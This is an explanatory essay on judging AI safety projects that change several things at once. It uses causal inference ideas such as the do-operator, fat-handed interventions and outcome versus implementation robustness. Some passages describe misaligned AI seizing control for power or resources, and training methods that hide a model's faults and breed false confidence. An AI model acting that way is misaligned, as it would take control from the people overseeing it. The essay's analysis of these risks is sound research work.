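# Evaluating AI safety work that changes several things at once

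## What a safety project is meant to change, and what else it changes

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep AI from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them. Practitioners usually justify a project by a single effect. For example, a new training technique should make AI models more honest, or a new law should make companies test their models before release. But most projects have several effects. A technique that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, and a more useful model attracts customers, investors and imitators, some of whom are careless.

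People who work on AI safety know that a project can change more than it is meant to. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, gives eight ways safety work might do more harm than good, including faster AI progress, a false sense of security and a concentration of power in too few hands. Schmied still leans, with little confidence, towards thinking the field has helped so far. The list alone settles little, because weighing its items against each other takes a few concepts and a way to diagram which effect leads to which.

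### Alignment, capabilities and the risks at stake

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, defines *alignment* as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and *misalignment* as its propensity to use them in ways that conflict with these. The definition leaves open whether the intentions that count are those of the developer, the user or society as a whole. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use a narrower definition, in which an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment in this sense is closer to obedience than to goodness, so an aligned system controlled by a tyrant would serve the tyrant. People fear misaligned systems because power and resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system with an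 unintended goal would have a reason to take control away from humans.

*Capabilities* are the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. They are separate from alignment. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) compares the difference to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

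*Timelines* are estimates of when AI of a stated level of ability will exist or be deployed (put into operational use). These two dates can differ, since a company may finish a model and hold it back. Forecasts vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, gave plausible scenarios for 2030 ranging from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration.

Hendrycks and Mazeika define an *existential risk* as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count. An *s-risk*, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which the *S-risk FAQ* describes as vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The victims might include digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether such minds can suffer.

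S-risk and extinction risk overlap but are not the same. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives some examples. A misaligned AI that wipes out humanity and does nothing further causes extinction without astronomical suffering. One that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations causes both. An AI that kept humans as pets would cause neither, but it would still prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential.

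### Expected value and counterfactual impact

Nobody knows in advance which of these outcomes a decision will lead to, so people who compare projects often reason in terms of *expected value*. They list the possible outcomes of an action, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the products:

$$\mathrm{EV}(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if someone takes that action, and $V(o)$ is how good or bad that outcome would be. A small change in the probability of something terrible can therefore count for more than a large change in the probability of something mildly unpleasant. The values come from moral views, so two people who agree on every probability may still rank projects differently if one gives suffering more weight.

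A project's expected *total effect* is the expected value of carrying it out minus the expected value of not doing so. This subtraction is easy to get wrong because the world would keep changing without the project, and other people may do the same work a few months later. The relevant measure is the project's *marginal* or *counterfactual* impact, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this idea to argue that an extra researcher on a crowded problem should expect to achieve less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to harm, defining a new model's marginal risk as only the risk it adds to that of existing technology.

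In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong debate about a training technique that relies on human ratings, one participant argued that if others would have developed the technique anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it must have had roughly no effect, good or bad. Another replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that most work in science and engineering has this kind of effect.

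That answer seems right. A team that excuses a harmful by-product because somebody else would soon have caused it has to apply the same test to the benefit it claims. The discounts for harm and benefit may differ. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that general capabilities research is not neglected, so a small advance there may only have come a little sooner than it otherwise would, while an advance in alignment might not have happened without the team. But this depends on the facts of each project. A safety team can also solve a practical problem that commercial researchers had not thought worth attention, in which case the capabilities advance might not have happened without it.

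### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph represents variables as points, called *nodes*, and direct effects as arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y means that a change in X would change Y even if every other variable in the graph stayed fixed. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct effect. Arrows joined head to tail form a path, through which one variable can affect another indirectly.

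Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, draws diagrams of this kind for dangerous technologies such as bioengineering. The main path runs from the development of hazardous knowledge, through its spread and use, to a harmful event such as a pandemic, then to the collapse of civilisation and finally to existential catastrophe. Some arrows skip steps. For example, a pathogen can escape from the laboratory that made it before anyone has shared the knowledge or put it to use. Stricter publication norms would not prevent this, because they act on the spread of knowledge, so someone who drew only the main path would overrate them.

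Arrows can also carry a sign. DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), uses one colour for effects that increase a variable and another for effects that decrease it. The sign of a whole path is the product of the signs along it, so two decreases make an increase. For example, a lock reduces burglary and burglary reduces a shop's profits, so the lock increases profits. If every path from an action to the outcome has the same sign, the graph is enough to tell whether the action helps. If the signs differ, the result also depends on the strength of each path, which a graph with only signs doesn't show.

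Such graphs are simplifications. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that tracing a failure back along one chain to a "root cause" leaves out feedback loops and diffuse influences like competitive pressure, and Convergence Analysis lists feedback among the things its diagrams do not capture. The standard way to represent feedback is to give a variable one node for each period, so that capabilities this year can affect alignment research next year, which can affect capabilities the year after. The graph gets larger, but the way to read it stays the same.

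### The example of a new training method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model by having people rate or compare its answers, then adjusting the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Suppose that a team develops and publishes a new way to train models from human feedback that needs fewer ratings and captures more accurately what the raters meant. The team wants to make advanced AI less likely to pursue goals that nobody wanted. Alignment is therefore the project's *target variable*, DiGiovanni's term for the quantity that an intervention is meant to change.

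The graph of this project has seven nodes. They are the method itself, alignment, capabilities, companies' confidence that their systems are safe, deployment dates, catastrophe risk and s-risk. "Catastrophe risk" here covers existential catastrophes that AI brings about, whether an AI system seizes control or people misuse one. The arrows are these:

| From | To | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Alignment | Models follow their developers' and users' intentions more closely |
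| Method | Capabilities | Models get better at the tasks people give them |
| Method | Confidence | Models look better behaved, and companies trust them more |
| Alignment | Deployment dates | Obedient models sell better, so companies release them sooner |
| Capabilities | Deployment dates | Models become worth releasing sooner |
| Confidence | Deployment dates | Companies see less reason to wait |
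| Alignment | Catastrophe risk | Lower risk that AI seizes control, possibly higher risk of misuse |
| Capabilities | Catastrophe risk | Fewer blunders, but more power to do damage |
| Confidence | Catastrophe risk | Companies relax other precautions |
| Deployment dates | Catastrophe risk | Earlier release leaves less time to solve remaining problems |
| Alignment, capabilities, confidence, deployment dates | S-risk | Direction unclear |

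The project is hypothetical, but safety researchers have argued for most of these arrows in real cases. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that developers apply human feedback to general tasks such as summarising text and writing code. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences can make it smarter. They call this kind of by-product a *capabilities externality*. They think its effect on safety is mixed, because a more intelligent model avoids some failures but is also easier to use for destruction.

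Confidence deserves a separate node because it can rise without any improvement in alignment. A method that removes a model's visible faults but leaves hidden ones in place would reassure a company as much as a method that removes both. Wei Dai, quoted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, makes a related argument. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow deployment while problems they can easily understand remain open, so solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika were less worried in 2022, when many companies had no credible safety effort that could mislead anyone, but they also advised the field to guard against false security.

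A safety project's effect on s-risk is the hardest to classify as an increase or a decrease. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, writes that solving alignment appears to be neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. Systems that carry out human wishes could still cause enormous suffering if those wishes were cruel or indifferent, and many misaligned systems would have no reason to cause it.

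### What the usual argument leaves out

The team might argue that its method is good because misalignment is bad and the method reduces it. That argument covers only one path on the graph, the one from the method through alignment to a lower risk that AI seizes control.

Some of the omitted routes don't pass through alignment. The method makes models more capable and companies more confident, and both changes lead to earlier deployment. These *off-target effects* would occur even if the method didn't improve alignment at all. Causal inference starts from an ideal case in which an intervention sets one variable and affects everything else only through that variable. The training method falls short of this ideal because it directly affects alignment, capability and companies' confidence.

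Other omitted routes do run through alignment, so a more precise method would not remove them. Effects that come about this way are *downstream effects* of the target variable. If aligned models sell better and companies therefore release them earlier, the change in alignment has caused the earlier release. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques also plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people can only carry out a plan with an AI system if it reliably does as they say. Downstream effects cast doubt on the premise that less misalignment is better, whereas off-target effects are compatible with that premise but undermine the step from it to the conclusion.

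The project may still be a good one. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of alignment methods for censorship, explicitly declines to call for a halt to alignment research. It argues that faulty alignment already hurts people and that the stakes rise as AI acts with less oversight. In the LessWrong debate *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant inferred that if RLHF had sped up AI, working on it had done net harm. The reply was that the size of a negative effect has to be compared with that of the positive ones. The team's argument also needs the premise that the method's other effects, taken together, don't cancel the gain. That premise is empirical and needs its own evidence.

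Ignoring side effects is riskier in AI safety than in much of life. A town that repairs a bridge need not model the effect on world trade. But a safety project can also change capabilities and deployment dates, which affect whether a catastrophe happens, just as alignment does, and there is no obvious reason to expect their influence to be much smaller.

The graph is also incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, then at the AI company Anthropic, used alignment research as his test case in an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that a promising technique might excite people into trying it instead of another approach, and that if the technique then failed and the other approach would have worked, the research would have done tremendous harm. None of the graph's seven nodes represents rival approaches. Adding nodes for them, for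 public opinion or for relations between governments would not guarantee that the graph included every important arrow.

The team could instead try to reduce the project's unwanted effects. It could keep the method secret, which would limit the spread of any gain in capabilities but would also prevent other companies from using the method to align their models. It could share the method only with developers it trusts, which would give them a commercial advantage. It could publish the method with a frank account of the faults it fails to fix, which might temper companies' confidence but would not limit the gain in capabilities. It could also abandon the project, with consequences that depend on who would develop something similar and when. Each option strengthens some effects and weakens others, and none affects alignment alone, so the problem is how to judge a project's total effect.

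## Surgical and fat-handed interventions in causal inference

A project's total effect combines its effect through its target variable with its effects by other routes. Causal inference, the study of how to establish what causes what and how strongly, has a precise way to separate the two. Researchers needed one because an experiment on one variable is misleading if it also disturbs another variable that affects the result.

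### The do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable:

$$X_i=f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i,\,U_i)$$

$\mathrm{Pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, the variables with arrows into it on a causal graph. $U_i$ stands for every influence on $X_i$ that the model leaves out. Pearl treats each equation as a separate mechanism, so we can disrupt one and leave the rest working.

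According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention that sets $X_i$ to the value $x_i$ replaces only the equation for $X_i$, which becomes $X_i=x_i$. The value $x_i$ is then substituted wherever $X_i$ appears in the other equations, which otherwise stay the same. Pearl writes this intervention as $do(X_i=x_i)$. On the graph, it removes the arrows into $X_i$ but keeps the arrows out of it.

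Setting a variable is different from observing it. Low air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings storms, so anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand would not bring one. In symbols:

$$P(\text{storm}\mid \text{low reading})>P(\text{storm}),\qquad P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low reading}))=P(\text{storm})$$

The second line of reasoning differs from the first because the intervention cuts the arrow from air pressure to the barometer.

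Observation alone sometimes cannot show what an intervention would do. In a model with the equations $Y=aX+U$ and $Z=bX+cY+V$, $Y$ affects $Z$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z=(b+ac)X+(cU+V)$, which no longer contains $Y$. Read causally, this equation implies that changing $Y$ would not affect $Z$. Both versions fit the same correlations between $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, but they predict different effects of $do(Y=y)$. For example, if $X$ is a company's spending on safety, $Y$ is the alignment of its models and $Z$ is its safety record, data on all three might not show whether better alignment improved the record or the spending did so in some other way.

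The intervention does not have to be feasible. The philosopher Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, repeats an example about the moon. Nobody can double its distance from the earth while holding everything else fixed, but we can still use Newtonian mechanics to calculate what the tides would then be. In the same way, it makes sense to ask what would happen if alignment alone improved, even if no real project could bring that about. But no theory of AI development is nearly as reliable as Newton's theory of gravity, so the answer is much less certain.

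### Woodward's conditions

The do-operator describes an ideal change but does not specify which real actions come close to it. The philosopher James Woodward proposed a test for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that an action $I$ must meet to count as an intervention on $X$ with respect to an outcome $Y$. In a drug trial, $I$ is the act of giving a patient a pill, $X$ is the amount of the drug in the patient's body, and $Y$ is recovery.

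1. **$I$ is the only cause of $X$.** The experimenter alone determines who gets the drug. Patients cannot buy it elsewhere or skip their doses.
2. **$I$ does not cause $Y$ by a route that avoids $X$.** Giving someone a pill must not help them except by way of the drug in it.
3. **Nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that avoids $X$.** The experimenter must not pick the patients who already look healthiest.
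4. **$I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, apart from those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.** Patients' diets and other medicines stay the same.

Dong uses a version with three conditions and names the failure of each. An action that leaves other influences on $X$ in place is a *soft* intervention. An action that reaches $Y$ without going through $X$ is "ham-handed (AKA fat-handed)". An action that shares a cause with $Y$, or is otherwise correlated with a separate cause of $Y$, is *confounded*.

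Woodward defines an intervention relative to a particular outcome, so an action can be surgical with respect to one outcome and fat-handed with respect to another. For example, if a pill stains the patient's teeth but the stains don't affect recovery, the pill may still be surgical with respect to recovery, though it would be fat-handed with respect to the patient's appearance.

This matters for AI safety because the outcome of interest is usually very broad, such as the risk of existential catastrophe or the value of the whole future, and almost any side effect has some influence on it. Few real projects could be perfectly surgical by this standard, so it is more useful to ask how much a project affects the outcome through other routes than whether it does so at all.

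### What makes an action fat-handed

Suppose a drug shortens an illness by two days, and a patient's belief in the treatment shortens it by one more. Giving the pill then shortens the illness by three days, but one of those days comes from the patient's belief, which would have had the same effect if the pill had contained only sugar. Giving the pill is therefore a fat-handed intervention on the amount of the drug in the body.

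The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker case, in which the drug does nothing and patients recover faster only because of the placebo effect. The experimenter did cause the improvement, but crediting the drug would be a mistake.

Whether an action is fat-handed depends on how its effects come about, not on how many it has. A medicine that lowers blood pressure might thereby prevent strokes, heart attacks and kidney damage. If it prevents them only by lowering blood pressure, it is a surgical intervention on blood pressure with respect to all three. A second medicine might have only two effects, lowering blood pressure and directly damaging the kidneys, but it would still be fat-handed with respect to kidney damage.

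The same test separates the downstream effects of the hypothetical training method from its off-target effects. A single change can be partly one and partly the other, as when companies release models earlier both because aligned models sell better (downstream) and because the method made the models more capable (off-target). The classification therefore applies to each causal path rather than to the variable it leads to.

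Heckerman and Shachter stated the requirement in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). They call a decision a *direct intervention* on $X$ if it can change $X$ and if any two options that would give $X$ the same value would also give every other variable in the model the same value. For a safety project, the test is to imagine that someone carries it out but alignment doesn't change. If capabilities or companies' confidence would still change, the project is not a direct intervention on alignment.

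Their examples show that whether an intervention is surgical can depend on details such as its size. A doctor who pays a patient a small sum to take a treatment probably affects the patient's health only through the treatment. A large sum might also affect it by letting the patient buy better health care. Similarly, a small safety grant might pay for a single study, while a large one might also pay to train researchers who later leave to work on capabilities.

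In another example, someone knowingly receives a large amount of stolen money. If they don't care where it came from, receiving it changes their happiness only by changing their wealth. Most people would also feel bad about the theft, so for them it affects happiness directly too. Heckerman and Shachter conclude that nobody can tell whether an action is a clean intervention without already knowing something about cause and effect. An experiment cannot supply all of that knowledge, because the researcher needs some of it to interpret the experiment.

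### Where the term comes from

It is hard to say who first used "fat-handed" in this sense. The idea dates back to at least the early 1990s, since Heckerman and Shachter credit a 1993 book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines with a formal definition of "direct manipulation" that agrees with their own. For the term itself, *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) cites six earlier works on what it calls "off-target or fat-hand interventions". The oldest is Scheines's 2005 paper, *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*.

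Philosophers later applied the term to a different problem. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain how a mechanism relates to its parts. An experimenter who changes part of a heart changes the whole heart in the same action, so it would be odd to say that the part had caused the whole to change.

In machine learning, *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) defines a fat-hand intervention as any intervention that targets more than one variable. In Choo and colleagues' general model, an attempted intervention affects a random set of variables, which may not include the intended one. They have in mind cases like CRISPR gene editing, which sometimes alters genes other than the one the scientist targeted.

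In one setting of their experiments, "fat hand with parameter $p$", an intervention always hits the intended variable and also hits each of its neighbours on the graph with probability $p$, independently of the others. They tested values of 0.5 and 0.9. If the target had four neighbours, an intervention would miss all four and hit only the target one time in 16 with $p=0.5$, and one time in 10,000 with $p=0.9$.

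The two kinds of definition usually agree, but they can differ when an action sets $X$ and also disturbs a cause of $X$ that influences the outcome only through $X$. The action changes two variables, so it is fat-handed by the machine-learning definition. It isn't by Woodward's, because the action already fixes $X$ and the disturbance therefore can't affect the outcome. Woodward's approach is better suited to judging a safety project, since what matters there is how the project affects the outcome, not how many things it changes.

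### Soft and confounded interventions

Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, explains soft interventions with an example about income. An experimenter could set every participant's income to a chosen amount, so that education and other usual causes no longer influenced it. A soft intervention would instead give each participant an extra $5,000, and better-educated participants would still tend to earn more.

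Nearly all safety projects are soft in this sense. A new training method may shift a model's alignment, but the training data, model size and the developer's priorities still influence it. This is not a defect, since a soft action may still have no effect on the outcome except through its target.

The word "surgical" has two meanings here. Eberhardt reserves it for interventions that break the usual influences on a variable, so a gift of $5,000 would not qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for a change in one variable that affects another only through the causal connection between them. In that sense, the gift could be surgical if all its effects came from raising income. The second meaning is the relevant one for side effects.

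People can mistake confounding for fat-handedness because both can make a target look more or less important than it is. Suppose the most careful AI companies are the first to adopt a new alignment method and later have fewer accidents. Their caution might explain both the adoption and the good record, and the method may have done nothing.

Confounding means that some of the observed difference in outcomes is not an effect of the action, whereas with a fat-handed action the whole difference may be a real effect, but some of it did not come through the target. Assigning the method to companies at random would remove the influence of their caution, but not the method's effect on capabilities, because every company that received the method would get that effect along with the improvement in alignment. Similarly, randomly choosing who gets a pill in a drug trial does not remove the placebo effect,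 which is why researchers give the other patients a dummy pill.

### Total cholesterol and the meaning of alignment

Sometimes the problem is the target variable itself. Dong describes an imaginary trial in which patients with a medium level of total cholesterol are 20 percent less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high level. Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of HDL, which protects the heart in this example, and LDL, which harms it. A patient can reach a medium total with medium amounts of both, or with little HDL and a lot of LDL, and these would have very different effects. The trial result therefore doesn't establish that lowering total cholesterol prevents heart disease.

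Spirtes and Scheines called this kind of change an *ambiguous manipulation* in 2004. Better experimental technique would not remove the ambiguity, even if it made the intervention perfectly surgical and free of confounding. Holding HDL fixed does not answer the original question about total cholesterol either, since the experiment then measures the effect of LDL. The solution is to study LDL and HDL as separate causes instead of treating total cholesterol as one.

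Obesity illustrates the difference between an ambiguous target and a fat-handed action. As Dong reports, the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued in 2008 that "the effect of obesity" on mortality is poorly defined, because losing weight through exercise and losing it through diet would change mortality by different amounts. Dong replies that this might only show that diet and exercise have effects of their own, and that obesity could still have a single, consistent effect. Comparing two weight-loss programmes does not settle whether it does, because that depends on how fat tissue causes disease.

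"Alignment" may be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, because its components have different effects on the outcome. People use the word to cover a model's honesty, obedience to users and refusal to help with harmful requests, among other things. More obedience lowers the risk that a model seizes control against people's wishes, but it may raise the risk that someone uses the model to do harm. More refusal lowers the risk of misuse. Two training methods could therefore raise an overall alignment score by the same amount but change the risk of catastrophe in opposite directions.

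In Dong's account, ambiguity also arises when people disagree about what a concept includes. Suppose some people take $X$ to consist of $A$ and $B$, while others also include $C$. If $C$ affects the outcome, "changing $X$" has no single effect. The definitions of alignment quoted earlier differ in this way. Some refer only to what designers or users want, while others include human values and norms.

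This disagreement affects which of a project's effects count as off-target. If alignment means doing what users want, then a rise in misuse by malicious users is a downstream effect of better alignment. If it means acting in line with humanity's values, then obeying a malicious user is no part of alignment, and the rise in misuse is an off-target effect. The harm and the project's total effect are the same under both definitions. People who disagree about whether a project is fat-handed may therefore agree about everything it does and differ only in how they define alignment.

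The comparison with cholesterol also has limits. A variable can be ambiguous with respect to one outcome and clear with respect to another. Most components of alignment plausibly affect the risk that AI systems seize control in the same direction, so treating them as one variable does little harm. Once the outcome includes misuse, it is safer to list the components separately. Dong points out that broad variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases, which may justify a moderate amount of ambiguity.

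A narrower definition can also leave out what matters. Dong, writing about race, warns that a researcher who simplifies a concept enough to make it precise may end up studying something else. For example, a team could define alignment as a model's score on a particular honesty test. The target would be clear, but the score might have little to do with whether the model would try to take control.

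A project can change several components of alignment without being fat-handed. Woodward has revised his conditions so that a change in the components of $X$ does not count as a route around $X$. A method that improves alignment by making models more honest therefore does not bypass alignment, because honesty is part of it. If the method also makes models better at writing code, that gain could be a separate route, because coding ability is not part of alignment.

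### When the target accounts for only part of the effect

Even when the target is clear and nothing is confounded, the effect of changing the target can differ from the effect of the action used to change it. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (Etievant and Viallon, 2019) derives the mathematical relationship between the two effects, using obesity at age 20 and cancer by age 50 as an example. The paper contains no estimates from patient data.

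An intervention can change a young person's weight only by changing the causes of obesity. Some of these causes affect cancer only through obesity, and the paper suggests that genetic predisposition to obesity might be one. Others, such as diet and exercise, may also affect cancer directly.

For causes that work through obesity alone, the method makes no difference. Any change that keeps people lean has the same effect on cancer as $do(X=\text{lean})$. For diet and exercise, the result is different. Let $w$ be a regime of diet and exercise, adjusted to each person, that keeps everyone lean. Then:

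$$P(Y\mid do(W=w))=P(Y\mid do(X=\text{lean},\,W=w))$$

The right-hand side describes a world in which people are lean and also follow the regime. It generally differs from $P(Y\mid do(X=\text{lean}))$, where they are lean and nobody has changed their habits. Two regimes that keep people equally lean could therefore lead to different cancer rates, for example if one involved 45 minutes of exercise a day and the other 72.

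Etievant and Viallon conclude that the effect of obesity accounts for only part of the effect of such a regime. Even a randomized clinical trial in which participants followed every instruction would measure the effect of the regime, not the effect of obesity.

"Part" may suggest something smaller than the whole, but that is true only if both routes work in the same direction. A simple example with made-up numbers shows what happens otherwise. Let $A$ equal 1 if a team carries out its project and 0 if it does not. The project raises the target variable $X$ by 2. Each unit of $X$ is worth 3 units of value. The project also has an off-target effect that costs 4. Leaving out the error terms, the equations are:

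$$X=2A,\qquad Y=3X-4A$$

Substituting the first into the second gives the total effect:

$$Y=3(2A)-4A=6A-4A=2A$$

The project is worth 2. Someone who considered only the target would multiply 2 by 3 and get 6, which is three times the actual value and is what the project would be worth if it were surgical. If the off-target effect had been −7 instead of −4, this estimate would still be 6, but the project would do net harm, with a total effect of −1.

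The opposite mistake is also possible. If $X$ rose by 2 and the outcome improved by 2, an observer might conclude that each unit of $X$ is worth only 1, when the true figure is 3. In AI safety, this could lead people to dismiss alignment as unimportant when the real problem was the side effects of one way of improving it. Whether more of the target would be good is a separate question from whether a particular project is a good way to get it. DiGiovanni calls the first outcome robustness and the second implementation robustness.

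If the off-target effect were exactly −6, the total effect would be zero. A comparison of the world with and without the project would show no difference, even though both routes were strong. Eberhardt notes that researchers usually assume effects do not cancel exactly, because exact cancellation requires a very specific combination of numbers. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not rule out effects that nearly cancel, which are hard to distinguish from no effect when data are limited.

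Adding the two routes together works here because neither changes the strength of the other. In a model without such interactions, as Etievant and Viallon show, the effect of $do(X)$ equals the part of the action's effect that goes through $X$. With interactions this is no longer generally true. Suppose the project makes AI more capable, and that alignment matters more in more capable systems, so that each unit of $X$ is worth 4 with the project and 3 without it:

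$$Y=3X-4A+AX$$

The total effect is now $6-4+2=4$, but there is no single answer to how much of it comes through the target. Raising $X$ by 2 adds 6 without the project's other effects and 8 with them, so the off-target effect subtracts 2 or 4, respectively. The total is 4 either way, so it remains a sound basis for a decision even when the division into routes is partly a matter of convention.

### Learning from fat-handed interventions

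A fat-handed intervention can still provide good evidence about its target if the researcher knows enough about the other route. Dong mentions two methods. If separate studies have measured what exercise does to mortality apart from its effect on weight, a researcher can subtract that amount from the total effect. In the linear example, subtracting the off-target effect of −4 from the total effect of 2 gives the target's contribution, 6. The other method is to measure a variable on the bypass route, such as patients' expectations in a drug trial, and adjust for it.

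Several fat-handed interventions together can reveal more than one, as long as they differ. Suppose that the cost of 4 in the linear example arises because the project raises capabilities by 4 units, each of which costs 1. An observer who knew neither the value of alignment, $\beta$, nor that of capabilities, $\kappa$, would have only one equation for the two unknowns:

$$2\beta+4\kappa=2$$

A second project that raised alignment by 3 and capabilities by 1, and had a total effect of 8, would supply another:

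$$3\beta+\kappa=8$$

The two equations give $\beta=3$ and $\kappa=-1$. Neither project was surgical, but together they show the effect of each variable. A second project that raised alignment by 4 and capabilities by 8 would not have helped, because its equation would have been the first one with every number doubled.

Liang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a harder problem, in which the causal variables are hidden and researchers see only a scrambled mixture of them, much as a camera records pixels and not objects. In one of their examples, $Z_1$ affects $Z_2$, which affects $Z_3$. One intervention on $Z_1$ and three different fat-handed interventions that each change both $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are enough to recover $Z_1$ and separate it from the other two, but not to separate $Z_2$ from $Z_3$. With one suitable intervention on each variable alone, researchers could recover all three.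 Fat-handed interventions thus require more data and still leave some variables mixed together.

This result depends on strong assumptions. Researchers must know the causal graph and which variables each intervention directly changed. Every intervention must cut its targets off from their usual causes, and the interventions on a group of variables must differ enough from one another. This last condition generalizes the requirement that the second equation not repeat the first.

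Choo and colleagues study how to find the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. Intervening on one of two connected variables shows which affects the other, because a change in the cause alters the effect and not the reverse. Intervening on both at once usually leaves the direction unknown. Their method keeps intervening until each uncertain arrow has had an intervention at exactly one end, or until its direction can be inferred from the other arrows. It requires a partly completed graph, the probability that each action hits only one end of an arrow, and a record of which variables each attempt actually hit.

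AI safety meets few of these requirements. Researchers can measure how a training method changes a model's honesty and its performance on other tasks, and they can compare methods that change the two in different proportions. This can show how fat-handed a method is. But the values of $\beta$ and $\kappa$ depend on how those changes affect the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can run the development of advanced AI many times and count how often it ends badly. Researchers have to estimate them from smaller incidents, comparisons with other technologies and arguments about how AI is likely to develop.

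## Two conditions a project must meet to do good on balance

A project needs both a target worth changing and a sound way of changing it. DiGiovanni turns this distinction, which he credits to Anni Leskelä, into two conditions:

- *Outcome robustness*: changing the target variable in the chosen direction would do more good than harm.
- *Implementation robustness*: the action would (i) move the target variable in that direction, and (ii) avoid changing other variables in ways that might outweigh the benefit.

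An intervention is robust, in DiGiovanni's sense, to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, above all considerations nobody has thought of yet. A project that fails one of the conditions may still turn out well, but its supporters have no solid grounds for expecting it to.

### Four ways a project can go

DiGiovanni draws four causal graphs, one per row, each running from an intervention to the total value of the future. The top row shows the case where everything works, in which we know how value depends on the target and the intervention changes only the target.

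In the next row, the intervention affects the target as planned, but the target has harmful effects of its own. In DiGiovanni's example, preventing a takeover by misaligned AI might mean that humans colonise space instead. He thinks it is unclear which would be better, because both categories are so broad. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and one that leaves humans one percent of it. An aligned AI might answer to benevolent or malevolent people.

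The third row shows an intervention that moves the target in the wrong direction. For example, safety work might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk that AI disempowers humanity. In the bottom row, the intervention does harm by also changing off-target variables. DiGiovanni imagines safety work that makes extinction from another cause more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

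Only the bottom row shows a fat-handed intervention. When the target itself does harm, even a perfectly surgical project would cause that harm, because it is a downstream effect of the target. A project that moves the target in the wrong direction may also be surgical, since all of its effect on the outcome could come through the target.

If the effects simply add up, one equation covers all four rows:

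$$T=\beta\,\Delta X+D$$

$T$ is the total effect, $\Delta X$ is the change in the target, $\beta$ is the value of each unit of that change, and $D$ is the sum of the off-target effects. When everything works, $\beta$ and $\Delta X$ are positive and $D$ is zero. The target backfires if $\beta$ is negative, the action backfires on the target if $\Delta X$ is negative, and the bypass routes do harm if $D$ is negative. The first two failures can cancel out, because the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta X$ is positive when both are negative. An alignment project that reduced alignment would do good in a world where alignment did harm, but nobody could sensibly plan on that.

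Part (ii) of implementation robustness rules out even side effects that only *might* outweigh the benefit. In the earlier example, $\Delta X$ was 2, $\beta$ was 3 and $D$ was −4, for a total of 2. If −4 is only the team's best guess and −8 is also plausible, the total could be −2. The project then fails the condition, even though the best guess is still that it helps.

A project can still do good overall even if it changes things other than its target. DiGiovanni adds that these off-target effects may be good on balance, or that the benefit through the target may outweigh the harm they do. Most defences of real safety projects will have to argue one of these two points.

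### The choice of target and outcome

Which condition a project fails depends partly on what the team names as its target. In the training method example, the target is alignment, so companies' confidence is an off-target variable. DiGiovanni is also correct to describe the same complacency as safety work moving its target the wrong way, because his target is the risk that AI disempowers humanity.

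A team could exploit this by choosing a target that makes one condition easy to meet, but its argument would still have just as large a gap. With a narrow target, like the honesty score mentioned earlier, the team can easily satisfy part (i) of implementation robustness but will struggle to show outcome robustness. If the target is the value of the whole future, outcome robustness holds by definition, and the whole difficulty is in showing that the project raises that value.

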